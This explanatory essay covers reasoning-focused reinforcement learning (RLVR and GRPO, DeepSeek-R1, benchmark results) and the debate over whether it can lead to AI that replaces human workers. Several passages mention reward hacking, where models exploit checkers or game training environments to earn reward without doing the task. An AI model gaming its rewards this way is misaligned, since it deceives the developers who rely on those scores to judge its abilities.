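# How far reasoning-focused reinforcement learning can take AI toward doing all human work

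## How reasoning training works and what replacing a worker would mean

Reasoning training is reinforcement learning of a language model on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a program that has to pass a set of tests. Researchers usually call it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. OpenAI announced its first model of this kind in September 2024, and since then language models' scores in mathematics, programming and multi-step computer work have risen quickly. Some researchers expect more of the same training to produce systems that can replace human workers. Others think it is a dead end, or that it needs an invention nobody has made yet.

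The two camps do not always disagree about the same thing, because "replacing a worker" can mean several things, some much harder to achieve than others. Which of these the training method could achieve depends partly on how it works.

### From text prediction to reasoning training

A language model is first trained to predict text. Developers run an enormous amount of writing through it and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it assigns a higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next in the text. The resulting base model holds a great deal of knowledge and can plausibly continue almost any document, but this stage rewards it for matching text, not for getting a problem right.

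Reasoning training comes after the text-prediction stage, usually mixed with other stages that make the model a usable assistant. The leading American companies disclose little about it. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5 (the report on capabilities and safety that accompanied the model in June 2026), Anthropic writes little more than that the model underwent "substantial post-training and fine-tuning" after text prediction. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published much more. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe two models. The simpler one, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, shows the method with little else added. They applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, skipping the usual intermediate stage in which a model imitates worked examples, because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would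 narrow what the model tried.

The reward came from a checker, which is the program, test suite, answer key or grading model that scores an attempt. For mathematics, the checker compared the final answer with the key. For programming, it compiled the code and ran it on prepared test cases. Answers in the right format earned a further reward, but no part of the reward depended on whether the reasoning was sound. Guo and colleagues chose not to use a neural network as the checker for reasoning tasks because they had seen models learn to exploit such checkers during large-scale training. This is called reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing what the task was meant to require.

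R1-Zero reasoned well, but it mixed Chinese and English in a single answer and did poorly at writing. DeepSeek therefore put its second model, DeepSeek-R1, through several more stages, including training on thousands of examples of readable reasoning and a final round of reinforcement learning with rewards modelled on human preferences. DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of that round's 1,700 steps, because using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

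### One training step

Suppose the model gets a competition problem and writes eight separate solutions. They differ because the model picks each token partly at random. The checker gives a correct solution 1 and an incorrect one 0. The training algorithm must then turn eight scores into a change of weights, and the method DeepSeek used, group relative policy optimization, does this by comparing the attempts with one another. Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced it as a cheaper variant of an older algorithm. Each attempt *i*, with reward $r_i$, receives an "advantage", which measures it against the mean *m* and the standard deviation *s* of the rewards in its group:

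$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

Say two of the eight solutions are right. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, which is 0.433. Each right solution gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. (The exact values depend on which convention for the standard deviation the programmer picks, as *OR Else* (2026) notes. Dividing by seven instead of eight inside the square root would give +1.62 and −0.54.)

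The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the two right solutions more probable and those in the six wrong ones less probable, in proportion to the advantages. A cap limits how much a single step can gain by changing the probabilities, and a small penalty keeps the model close to an earlier copy of itself. The cycle then repeats with the next problems.

Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the method gives every token in a solution the same advantage. If a correct solution contains a pointless detour, the training step strengthens the detour too. Training favors useful moves over useless ones only across many attempts, because the useful ones appear more often in successful solutions.

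The textbook also points out that dividing by the standard deviation favours lopsided groups. The formula gives these values for a group of eight:

| Right solutions out of eight | Advantage of a right one | Advantage of a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A correct attempt is reinforced most strongly when it is the only success among the eight. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and every numerator in the formula is zero. The checker's scores then contribute nothing to the change in weights, and the computation used to generate the attempts is wasted. *DAPO* (2025) describes an openly published training system that discards such groups and samples further problems until the batch contains only groups with both successes and failures.

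Discarding groups whose attempts all succeed or all fail keeps training efficient, but hard problems still require many attempts. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that if each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it takes an average of 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) − 1 attempts to get at least one success and one failure. That is about 10 attempts at a success rate of 10%, about 100 at 1%, and about 1,000 at 0.1%. At zero, no number of attempts is enough. Even mixed groups may train the model poorly. According to *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026), when the success rate is below one half, resampling until a group is mixed amplifies the penalty on wrong answers more than the reward for right ones, so on hard problems the model mostly learns to avoid the mistakes it happened to make.

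*Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) calls the whole process "largely blind exploration" because the training signal shows whether the model's answer was right but gives no hint of what to try instead. The paper's remedy is to train a second copy of the model to break a problem into sub-questions, which serve as hints for the first.

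So reasoning training needs a model that already succeeds occasionally. Researchers disagree about how strict this limit is. Practice on easier problems may enable a model to solve ones it always fails today. Or the training may only make the model reliable at problems the base model could already solve occasionally, which is why experimenters track pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct.

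### From o1 to agents

OpenAI's o1 made the approach famous. The company's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (12 September 2024), compared o1 with its earlier model GPT-4o on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for the strongest high-school students in the United States. GPT-4o solved 12% of the 2024 problems on average, and o1 solved 74%. Accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more inference compute, the computation a finished model uses while working on a task, mostly to write longer reasoning. The model also outscored people with doctorates on a science test, but OpenAI cautioned that this did not make it more capable than a PhD "in all respects", a caution that applies to most results of this kind.

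DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025 with a openly published method. Its AIME result is in one way better evidence than OpenAI's, because it tracks a single model through training, whereas OpenAI compared two different models. R1-Zero began at 15.6% and ended at 77.9%. During training, its answers grew longer without anyone asking for it, and it began writing "wait" and rechecking its own steps. Guo and colleagues report 16 attempts per question, 32 questions per step and 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. People learn few skills through that kind of repetition, and few workplace tasks would permit it. This training best suits replayable tasks, which the model can start thousands of times from exactly the same point.

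R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator, and DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests took too long to run. Developers trained the next generation of models in environments, which package a task with the software it runs in and a checker. A coding environment might contain a repository with a known bug, a command line, and the tests that a fix has to pass. Models that act through software over many steps are called agents.

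It is unclear how much of an agent's ability to complete long tasks comes from its training. *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, a 2025 Interconnects essay by Lambert, discusses Deep Research, an OpenAI agent that compiles reports from the web. OpenAI had said that it trained the agent on tasks requiring a browser and Python, using the same methods as for o1. Lambert infers that this training made the model more robust at individual steps, and that its ability to work through long tasks comes from prompting and from letting it run. This is an outsider's reading of a short launch post, but if it is right, an agent's success at a long task in 2025 did not show that anyone had trained a model on long tasks from end to end.

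Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the company's newest models had settled two open questions about black holes, designed three working electronic devices, and put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a computer-checkable form in 30 hours. Two months earlier, Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, wrote in One Useful Thing's *The Overhang* that the preceding Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could reliably do weeks of human work "when properly guided and harnessed".

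### Most tasks, a whole job, all work

Mollick's qualification about guidance helps distinguish three claims that people often confuse. One is that AI can do most of the tasks in a job, while a person chooses the tasks, supplies the background and judges the results. A much stronger claim is that AI can do everything an employer gets from a remote worker, month after month, with no more checking than that worker would need. The strongest is that AI can do all human work, including the work of nurses, electricians and cooks, which takes capable robots as well as capable models. Replacing a worker, in the ordinary sense, means that the employer no longer needs the person, which corresponds to the second claim.

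Doing most of a job's tasks is not the same as doing the job. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists features of workplace tasks that tests usually leave out: the tasks are connected to other tasks, they involve other people, their goals may be unclear or change halfway through, and colleagues can disagree afterwards about whether the work was any good. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a sceptical essay on software-task measurements, adds that a software engineer may oversee a project for months or years, which a test made of day-long tasks cannot capture.

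Mollick's own trials of Fable 5.2, described in his newsletter One Useful Thing in November 2026, show what the supervisor still contributes. He asked the model to turn a famously demanding 1941 literature course into something enjoyable. The first version was accurate but no fun, and the second was a children's game with bells to ring. The model fixed each problem in minutes once Mollick complained, but it hadn't caught any of them itself. When he asked for an original research paper, the model found a good question and a clever design, then produced 182 pages because it answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. He also had it plan a business and judged the plan plausible, but he stopped the experiment before finding out whether the model could run the business. These trials, by one professor on tasks he chose himself, fit the first claim well but don't test the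 second.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported in the Mythos 5 system card that, after extensive internal use, the model did not seem close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers, especially the senior ones. Anthropic has released stronger models since then.

The term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) blurs the same distinctions. OpenAI's charter, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system that needs a person's constant help is not autonomous, so this definition includes the second claim. It also goes further, because the system must outperform people, and do so across most of the economy. It is weaker than the third claim, which covers all work, and it doesn't specify how much physical labour counts. Sam Altman's *Our principles*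 (2026) restated OpenAI's mission in April without defining AGI.

Mollick's November 2026 definition of AGI is narrower. It requires an AI to match the majority of experts in "most intellectual tasks you can do with a computer", which he says leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most actual jobs. This corresponds to the first claim, limited to computer tasks. By that standard he called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI", because it still fell well below human level in parts of many tasks. Employers could still need their staff after a system met Mollick's definition, but this would be very unlikely if it met OpenAI's.

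There are three possible answers to whether reasoning training can get from the first claim to the second, and perhaps to the third. They roughly follow a division Lambert draws in the Interconnects essay. The first is that more tasks, domains and computation would be enough, with no major new algorithm. Guo and colleagues come close to this view when they write that machines trained this way are poised to surpass people at any task a checker can evaluate effectively. They concede that for work such as writing, where a dependable checker is hard to build, scaling up the method "remains an open challenge".

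The second answer is that reasoning training needs only modest additions to produce AI that can do all human work. The model would still make attempts and receive rewards, but on tasks whose outcomes take hours or days to arrive. Lambert estimates that each attempt would grow from 10,000–100,000 tokens to between one million and 100 million, with perhaps a single reward at the end to assign credit across all of them. He was mildly pessimistic about this in 2025, because harder tasks offer fewer chances to run many attempts in parallel. He also thought it would take "major discoveries", so the additions may not be modest.

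The third answer is that replacing a worker requires a different kind of ability. The usual candidate is learning on the job, which means making lasting improvements from experience after release. Today's models can't do this if their weights stay fixed once training ends. Lambert expected it to require a scientific breakthrough that nobody can schedule.

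## The case that many checkable tasks will produce a general worker, and the case against

The largest AI companies are betting on the simplest answer Lambert describes, that more tasks, more domains and more computation will be enough. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast, summed up the bet there in June 2026, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. The argument is that if companies train models on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of varied environments, the models will become general problem-solvers that can pursue an open-ended goal for weeks despite errors and ambiguity, which would more or less be AGI. Patel doubts that this will work, but he takes the argument seriously.

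The argument has four premises:

1. Reasoning training can bring a model to expert level on any task that has a reliable checker and that the model can attempt often enough.
2. Companies can build such tasks in sufficient number and variety.
3. Besides the tasks themselves, the training teaches general skills, such as planning, recovering from errors and learning new things within a session.
4. Those skills carry over to work for which nobody built an environment, including work that takes months and involves other people.

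If all four are true, a model could join a company straight after training and do a remote worker's job. Few critics still dispute that training produces expert performance on checkable tasks. Critics instead question whether there will be enough such tasks, whether models learn general skills from them, or whether those skills carry over from the training environment to the workplace.

### What the defenders expect

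Sholto Douglas, who works on scaling up reinforcement learning at Anthropic, defended the bet in a May 2025 conversation with Patel, *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* He thought the method had conclusively reached expert level only in competitive programming and mathematics. Models had shown they could solve very hard problems, but not yet that they could work for a long time. He thought the main limit was feedback, since models do well where developers can give them a good feedback loop and struggle where they can't. He saw nothing in the algorithm that would stop it from teaching a model new things. DeepMind's Go and chess programs had surpassed the best human players by learning from reward alone, and he expected language models to do the same, given enough computation and a clean enough reward.

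Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research, went further in a 2025 Sequoia Capital interview, *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. He named three fundamental ideas: the transformer (the network design behind today's language models), large-scale text prediction, and reasoning. He predicted that people looking back from 2035 would find no new fundamental idea after these, only scaling and very hard refinement. He based this partly on OpenAI's history. In 2020, when OpenAI had just trained GPT-3, its staff could already foresee most of what was to come, including models that operate a computer and models that think for longer before answering.

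McGrew also argued that reasoning skills generalize. He called intelligence a "thin" problem because progress on it applies everywhere, so that work on mathematics also improves legal reasoning. He offered no measurements for this. He expected progress to slow from its 2025 pace as researchers used up the easy improvements to reasoning, which was still a new technique.

The optimists' favourite precedent is language research. Researchers once treated translation, summarization and question answering as separate problems that needed separate systems. Then companies trained large models to predict text, and the same model could do all of them. *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from recursive self-improvement?"), a Chinese account by 张 of a September 2026 discussion, includes a recollection from John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines.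 He recalls that in OpenAI's early days people felt text prediction would never lead to intelligence, because the important parts of language make up so little of the prediction error that noise would drown them out. Researchers assumed they would need a better objective, but they didn't. Schulman sees the spread of skill from checkable tasks to less checkable ones as another generalization that nobody had reason to expect beforehand.

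The precedent is a good reason not to dismiss the bet on intuition alone. One important difference is that the text already existed. Kyle Vedder, a robotics researcher, notes in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that almost every newly collected web page contained something novel, from a new kind of typo to a new fact about the world, which kept models from merely memorizing. No comparable stock of environments exists, so somebody has to build each one.

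Douglas has a fallback argument that depends little on carry-over and almost entirely on the premise about supply. He told Patel that even if algorithmic progress stopped, existing algorithms would be enough to automate white-collar work, provided companies had enough of the right data. Trenton Bricken, his colleague at Anthropic, expected this within five years even if developers had to teach the model every task separately, because the wages at stake would easily justify the expense.

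Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, rejected the fallback and cited the companies' own spending as evidence against them. A supply chain had grown up to sell them environments that teach a model to navigate a browser or build a financial model in Excel. He argued that this training would be pointless if the companies were close to a system that learns as people do. He also denied that anyone could automate even one job by building in a fixed set of skills.

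Bricken had already answered part of this in May 2025, when he said that people need to be shown things too, and that someone who had never opened Photoshop would look for a video of another person using it. That is true, but the bigger difference is in how much instruction a learner needs. The person watches one video, whereas a model in training makes millions of attempts.

### Work that has no quick checker

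Much paid work has no answer key. Douglas himself thought AI was more likely to produce Nobel-winning science than a Pulitzer-winning novel, because scientific work has more checkable intermediate steps, while a novel depends on taste throughout. This objection is to the premise about supply. If only a small part of the economy's work is checkable, companies can't build environments for the rest.

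The usual reply is that tasks can be checked without an answer key. Douglas pointed to an OpenAI paper in which doctors posed medical questions and wrote criteria for marking the answers, such as whether the response mentions a particular condition or recommends a particular step. He said the models answered very well and could also do the grading. His rule of thumb is that a model can probably apply any criterion that an ordinary person could. He was less confident about grading that takes expertise or taste. He mentioned a friend at an AI company who had tried to teach models to write and had trouble hiring writers whose taste the friend trusted.

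In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Will Brown, who leads applied research at the AI company Prime Intellect, discusses harder tasks, where nobody can write the scoring rule in advance but people can recognize good or bad work after an agent has done it. He looks for ways to turn these imperfect judgments into a repeatable learning process. If that works, a company could train on far more kinds of work, though it would still need a person or model that can judge the work well.

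Douglas also argues that very long tasks can be easier to judge than short ones. For example, it is easy to check whether a model made money on the internet, and making money would require a hierarchy of skills that nobody had to grade separately. The history of mathematics training gives this some support. Lambert recalls in Interconnects that researchers once expected to need an additional model to grade each intermediate step, but rewarding only the final answer worked better. He warns, however, that as rewards become rarer, training can change more of the intermediate steps in ways that are hard to detect, which leaves more room for reward hacking.

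These replies don't answer the whole objection, and two of the bet's more optimistic supporters give evidence for what remains. 张 reports Schulman's view that deciding what people actually want would be the last thing left to humans even if AI did all the technical work. He says the teams that refine models after training on text prediction are large because people have to judge how a model should behave in countless situations. In Sequoia Capital's interview, McGrew similarly concedes that a model's personality is a "thick" problem that takes a great deal of human effort. A worker who can't tell what the employer wants needs supervision, however well they do the task once somebody has defined it. Experiments on transfer are needed to find out whether training on checkable tasks improves this kind of judgement.

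### Work that a model cannot replay

Patel's main objection in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay is that a task must be replayable, or "grindable" in his word, as well as checkable. Coding fits perfectly because a developer can remove a feature from a software repository and have a thousand agents each try to restore it in their own copy.

Patel's counterexamples are building a business, winning a court case, trading at a profit and helping a candidate win an election. All of these have clear outcomes, but the attempt has to take place in the world, and the result may take months or years to arrive. Nobody can rerun the same election a thousand times with small changes to find out which decision won it. Patel acknowledges that reinforcement learning researchers have long recognized this as an unsolved problem, because the learner can't reset its surroundings, which keep changing while it learns.

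DeepSeek's training took 10,400 steps, with 512 attempts in each. If every attempt were a business that took six months to show a result, the training would take 5,200 years, even with all 512 businesses in each step running at the same time. A company could use fewer steps, or reward early signs of success instead of waiting for the result, but it would have to cut the time by a factor of a thousand to finish in about five years.

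Understanding AI's *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* reaches a similar conclusion from robotics. Engineers use the term "sim-to-real gap" for the performance a robot loses when it moves from simulation to the real world. The company Figure taught a robot to walk in simulation, where it got years of practice in a few hours, and the skill worked on the physical robot without changes. Hammering a nail proved much harder because a hammer, unlike a floor, shifts in the robot's hand, and a small error in the simulated friction can teach a technique that fails with a real hammer.

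The newsletter argues that programming and mathematics resemble walking in this respect, because programming languages have exact rules and Lean, a language for writing computer-checkable proofs, gives mathematics the same property. Most office work involves other people and the wider world, which nobody can simulate well. The newsletter therefore argues that AI is unlikely to overrun law, finance or architecture in 2027 as it did software in 2026. Yet the best models now score above 85% on GDPval, a test of professional tasks, up from a leading score of 47.6% a year earlier. In GDPval a model receives documents and produces a document, so the test leaves out most of the interaction that is decisive in the newsletter's argument.

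Not all roboticists would accept the comparison. Vedder expects robots to develop as language models did, with large-scale imitation first and reinforcement learning in simulation afterwards. He thinks the remaining research problem is to build the simulations from recordings of the real world. If he is right, the gap in robotics comes from poor simulators, and better ones will shrink it. Office work might follow the same course if companies could simulate customers and colleagues accurately enough, but people are probably harder to simulate than physical objects.

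The leading AI companies are budgeting billions for environments, but the investor Brian Zhan argues in a 2026 conference talk, *The RL Environment Land Grab*, that models can game any environment people design and that lasting signal comes from the real world. His examples include Periodic Labs, which uses experiments to verify the materials its AI proposes. Zhan's view is consistent with Patel's diagnosis, but he treats the problem as a reason to run more experiments rather than as a barrier. However, repeating an experiment on a material is far easier than repeating a legal trial.

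Patel denies that companies can build environments for large parts of the economy, so the bet depends on skills carrying over from training environments to other work. He calls it an open empirical question whether they will. For all he knows, a model trained on enough environments might have given Lyndon Johnson better advice on winning his 1948 Senate race than Johnson's own instincts did. Patel asks whether spending a trillion dollars on environments, instead of billions, would settle the question.

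Patel's one piece of evidence that skill on short tasks doesn't extend to long ones is thin. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told him that a model may get worse if it trains on short contexts and then has to work with long ones. Patel takes this as a hint but admits that he may be reading too much into it. Amodei was explaining how models handle long text, a narrower question than whether they can run a long project. By contrast, Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at the AI company Baseten, told 张's readers that generalization across task lengths is one reason reinforcement learning has produced such steady progress.

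### Computer use as a test case

Computer use, in which a model operates ordinary software by clicking, typing and dragging, is a way to test the replayability argument. The results are often easy to check, since an online order, for example, either goes through or doesn't. Yet in June 2026 Patel found that models had improved much more slowly at computer use than at coding or mathematics. His explanation is that a thousand agents can't practise the same checkout on Amazon's website, because Amazon would detect the bots and block them. Companies can make copies of Slack, Gmail and other common applications, but he thought this took too much labour to do on a large scale.

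Patel himself mentions two rival explanations, that models are trained on much less good visual material than text before reasoning training begins, and that video fills the context window quickly. A year earlier, Douglas blamed priorities, saying that companies put their people on coding first because it was worth more. He saw nothing "fundamentally different" between computer use and software engineering, except that computer use was slightly harder to turn into a feedback loop. He added that researchers work on what they respect, and that a model that beats them at a mathematics contest impresses them more than one that builds a better spreadsheet.

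These two explanations are hard to tell apart. A company that began to take computer use seriously would start by building copies of websites, so scores should then rise whether they had been held back by a lack of replayability or a lack of attention. A better test would be a field where companies invest heavily but still can't build copies of the setting in which the work is done.

Douglas predicted that by May 2026 a model would be able to apply three successive effects to a chosen photo in Photoshop, and that flight booking would be solved. He expected the model to be able to click through tax software by then, but would not trust it to do someone's taxes alone. He expected reliable handling of company expense receipts by the end of 2026. For coding, he forecast agents that could do close to a day of a junior engineer's work within the year. The coding forecast now looks cautious compared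 with Mollick's report of weeks of guided work. Patel complained about computer use a month after the date Douglas set for Photoshop and flights, which suggests that Douglas was too hopeful about those tasks, though Patel didn't test either one.

When Patel pressed Douglas about taxes, Douglas repeatedly answered that models would manage them if someone at one of the companies cared enough to train for it. Patel took this to mean that a model would still be unable to do what nobody had explicitly trained it to do. Bricken thought it could, given access to the accounts and a memory system. This disagreement matters more to the bet as a whole than the dates do. If each new kind of task needs someone inside an AI company to push for it, the training is adding kinds of work one at a time and has not yet produced a general worker.

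Scores have since gone up. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) describes a demanding successor to a standard test of computer use. Agents take more than 250 steps per task on average, compared with fewer than 30 in the first version, and most tasks require them to carry information between two or more applications. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which tests an agent on the new version, reports that it contains 108 professional workflows, which take people a median of about 1.6 hours to complete. In September 2026, about three months after the benchmark's release, Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* listed scores of 72.6% for OpenAI's model and 72.9% for Anthropic's.

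Those are high scores for such a new test, and they make it hard to argue that computer use is beyond current methods. It is less clear what they measure. The benchmark has a strict score, which counts a task only if the agent completes it perfectly, and a more generous one that gives partial credit. It is unclear which one Journal du Net used in its comparison. The scores also depend on the agent's tools. The benchmark's main official entries generally work through the screen alone, but the agent in *LongHorizon-Harness* can also type commands and run scripts, which turns part of an office task into a coding task.

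A more basic difficulty is that OSWorld 2.0 is itself a replayable environment. It runs on 31 websites that the testers host themselves, and a language model plays the user when a task calls for a user's information or permission. Doing well shows that a model can handle realistic copies of websites and people. It may handle real ones equally well, but this test cannot establish that.

Copied websites and applications plausibly helped narrow the gap with coding, especially since companies were already buying browser environments in 2025, but nobody outside those companies can confirm it. The gap hasn't closed. The same two models score lower on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, at 57.9% and 55.8%, but the tests differ in difficulty, so these percentages are weak evidence of which skill is ahead. Task length is a somewhat better guide. On office tasks that take a person an hour or two, the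 models still lose more than a quarter of the credit, while in coding they can do weeks of work under guidance. On AutomationBench, which covers routine business processes, they score only 41.4% and 31.4%.

Patel had predicted this kind of improvement. He expected computer use to advance quickly, and perhaps to be solved soon, once models could write faithful copies of applications themselves. If it is solved, the defenders can point to success in a large and valuable field, but his argument about elections and businesses will be unaffected, because software is among the easier parts of the world to copy.

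### How much practice a model needs

The replayability problem exists only because models learn slowly. If they needed as little practice as people do, a few real court cases might be enough. Patel roughly estimates that a model in training learns from examples about a millionth as efficiently as a person. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* compares its author, who qualified for a driving licence after 50 supervised hours, with Waymo's self-driving system, which has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation.

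At an average of 30 miles an hour, the learner drove 1,500 miles, so Waymo's cars have driven about 130,000 times as far on real roads. That ratio somewhat overstates the difference, because a teenager already has years of experience in seeing and moving, and Waymo's mileage includes all the driving its cars did after they had become competent. But no plausible correction for these two factors would eliminate the gap.

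The defenders mostly concede the point. Douglas agreed in 2025 that there was no evidence of models learning as quickly as humans. Bricken suspected that size was part of the reason, since larger models learn from fewer examples. He compared the human brain's estimated 30 to 300 trillion synapses with the about two trillion parameters in a large model of the time, but admitted that he didn't know how to convert synapses into parameters.

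Reinforcement learning also appears inherently wasteful. A right-or-wrong verdict on a whole attempt conveys at most one bit of information, whereas the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts the upper bound for text prediction at about 16 bits per token. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, thinks the number of bits is an incomplete measure. According to 张's account, he says that a model imitating worked examples has to match every token, so most of what it learns is noise, while the checker's single bit concerns exactly what matters.

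According to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, optimists mainly reply that the inefficiency of training doesn't matter commercially, because a company pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. They argue that users need the finished model to learn quickly within a session, and that models have been getting better at this.

The optimists' reply is convincing for coding. Millions of people need the same skill, and the tasks can be replayed, so a company can buy the practice with computation and inefficient learning only adds to the expense. The reply is much less convincing for skills that depend on scarce experience, where inefficiency is an obstacle because a company can't buy more attempts at any price. The rest of the reply depends on how much a model can learn within its context window, which is where the dispute about learning on the job begins.

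### Doubts about the whole approach

In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (September 2026), Patel asked Schulman, Millidge and O'Neill what the most likely technical reason would be if superintelligence had not transformed the world by 2036.

If skills learned on checkable tasks failed to carry over to other work, the result would be what Millidge describes as a permanent sim-to-real gap. AI might become extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or an environment, yet never generalize properly beyond them. Millidge considers this unlikely because he already sees reinforcement learning generalize in practice.

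Schulman agreed with Millidge's scenario and described a pattern that might prolong it. A new model amazes people, some call it AGI, and after a month or so of use it starts to seem dumb. Each model catches up with humans in some areas, but the work is then limited by the areas where the model's judgement is weaker or where it can't check itself well enough. A model can write far more code than a person without making that person a hundred times more productive. Schulman didn't know how many times the cycle would repeat. His account is compatible with all four premises if carry-over is gradual and uneven.

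O'Neill's doubt is more fundamental. He wondered how far transformers plus reinforcement learning are from the best learner that could run on a chip. He observed that Moore's law looked like a smooth line for decades but depended on a series of separate inventions, and that reinforcement learning was another such invention, arriving when returns from text prediction were falling. Progress may need another, and he isn't sure that models trained in today's environments could find it. That possibility challenges the premise that more of the same training produces general skills.

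Patel had asked the three to imagine failure, and their actual forecasts were much more optimistic. 张 reports their estimates for an AI that can work as a remote employee, carrying out complex projects over a month and cooperating with other people:

| | Estimate | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| O'Neill | about 1 year | about 2 if the AI has to work through a browser |
| Schulman | about 1 year | good at some things, less good at others |
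| Millidge | 3 years | real work has a long tail of odd tasks |

These were quick answers from people who build and train models, so they deserve some weight, but not much. The caveats are at least as informative as the numbers. O'Neill's extra year for browser work implies that he still saw computer use as a weakness. Schulman's unevenly skilled worker might do most of a job's tasks without replacing the person who has the job. Millidge also expected that, even once AI generally surpasses top experts, there would be many areas a model could learn in principle but that nobody had devoted compute to, which is close to Douglas's remark about taxes.

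Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, rejects the approach. "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs," Transformer quotes him as saying before he left Meta in 2025. He denies the premise about general skills because, he argues, a system that learns by predicting words or pixels lacks a good enough model of cause and effect to plan with. He proposes instead a world model, which would predict the results of an action from a compressed description of the situation that omits the detail. An agent could then try out actions internally before choosing one, and would need less trial and error. A robot running an early version, Meta's V-JEPA 2, moved objects it had not seen before on command.

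Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, doesn't single out any one premise. He describes 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, and says that the field has now returned to research, "just with big computers". His view implies that companies can't produce a general worker merely by adding more of what they already have, which directly contradicts McGrew's prediction for 2035.

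Neither man bases his doubt on measurements showing that scaling has failed. Transformer's article is sympathetic to the search for alternatives but acknowledges that there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. LeCun's approach has not yet shown results on the kind of work at issue, because planning with world models is so far limited to fairly short, specific tasks.

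## Whether a worker must keep learning on the job, and what each side predicts

In December 2025, Patel argued that if models will soon learn on the job, companies have no reason to pay to train them in advance to use Excel and web browsers, and if they won't, AGI is not near. He found it confusing that people who expect AGI within a few years are often also enthusiastic about scaling up reasoning training. By AGI he means roughly a system that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, which would replace workers rather than just help them.

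Patel's best example comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had recently been looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only resembled one. The AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that a model would be easy to train for it. Patel thought this missed the point, because the slides' appearance depends on how one particular laboratory prepares them, and that laboratory will soon have another small task of its own. Building a training pipeline for each task would cost more than it saved. He argues that human workers are valuable because nobody has to build such a pipeline for each task they learn.

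### Testing the dilemma

The claim that rehearsal would be pointless is the weaker half of the argument. Doctors learn a great deal on the job, but they still go to medical school first. A company can train a model to use a browser once and have the skill in every copy, which no employer of humans can do. Patel accepts this for common tools, but he answers that most jobs also depend heavily on skills specific to one company, which models have no efficient way to acquire. That is a good reason to think models will need more than rehearsal, though rehearsal would still be useful.

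The spending is also weaker evidence of the companies' expectations than Patel takes it to be. He himself thinks human-level learning on the job may take another five to ten years, and a skill a company buys today can earn back its cost long before then.

Rehearsal might even teach a model to learn on the job. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict text, and the model turned out to be able to learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt. A reader commenting on Patel's essay suggested that training in enough varied environments could similarly teach agents to work out an unfamiliar situation as they went along, taking notes. The Excel exercises would then matter less for teaching Excel than for giving the model practice at handling something new. Experiments are needed to test whether training transfers in this way.

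The other half of the dilemma, that AGI can't be near without learning on the job, is harder to dismiss. Optimists told Patel that reasoning training only has to produce a superhuman AI researcher, whose copies would then solve the learning problem. He finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could discover what people have been seeking for most of a century. The commenter thought no special insight was necessary, because if AI made ordinary research about five times faster, the remaining 5 to 15 years of work would take one to three. That argument depends on whether a speed-up of that size is realistic.

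The commenter also argued that many copies of a model could learn a job together. Tens of thousands of copies could report the tasks they did badly, build environments for those tasks and train on them. The group might master a new job sooner than a person would, even if it needed a thousand times as much data. The commenter made an exception for winning a war, because nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars. This is another example of the replayability problem. The biologist's slides fall in between, because the work is repeatable but one laboratory may not produce enough of it to justify the effort.

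### Why it is hard to keep updating the weights

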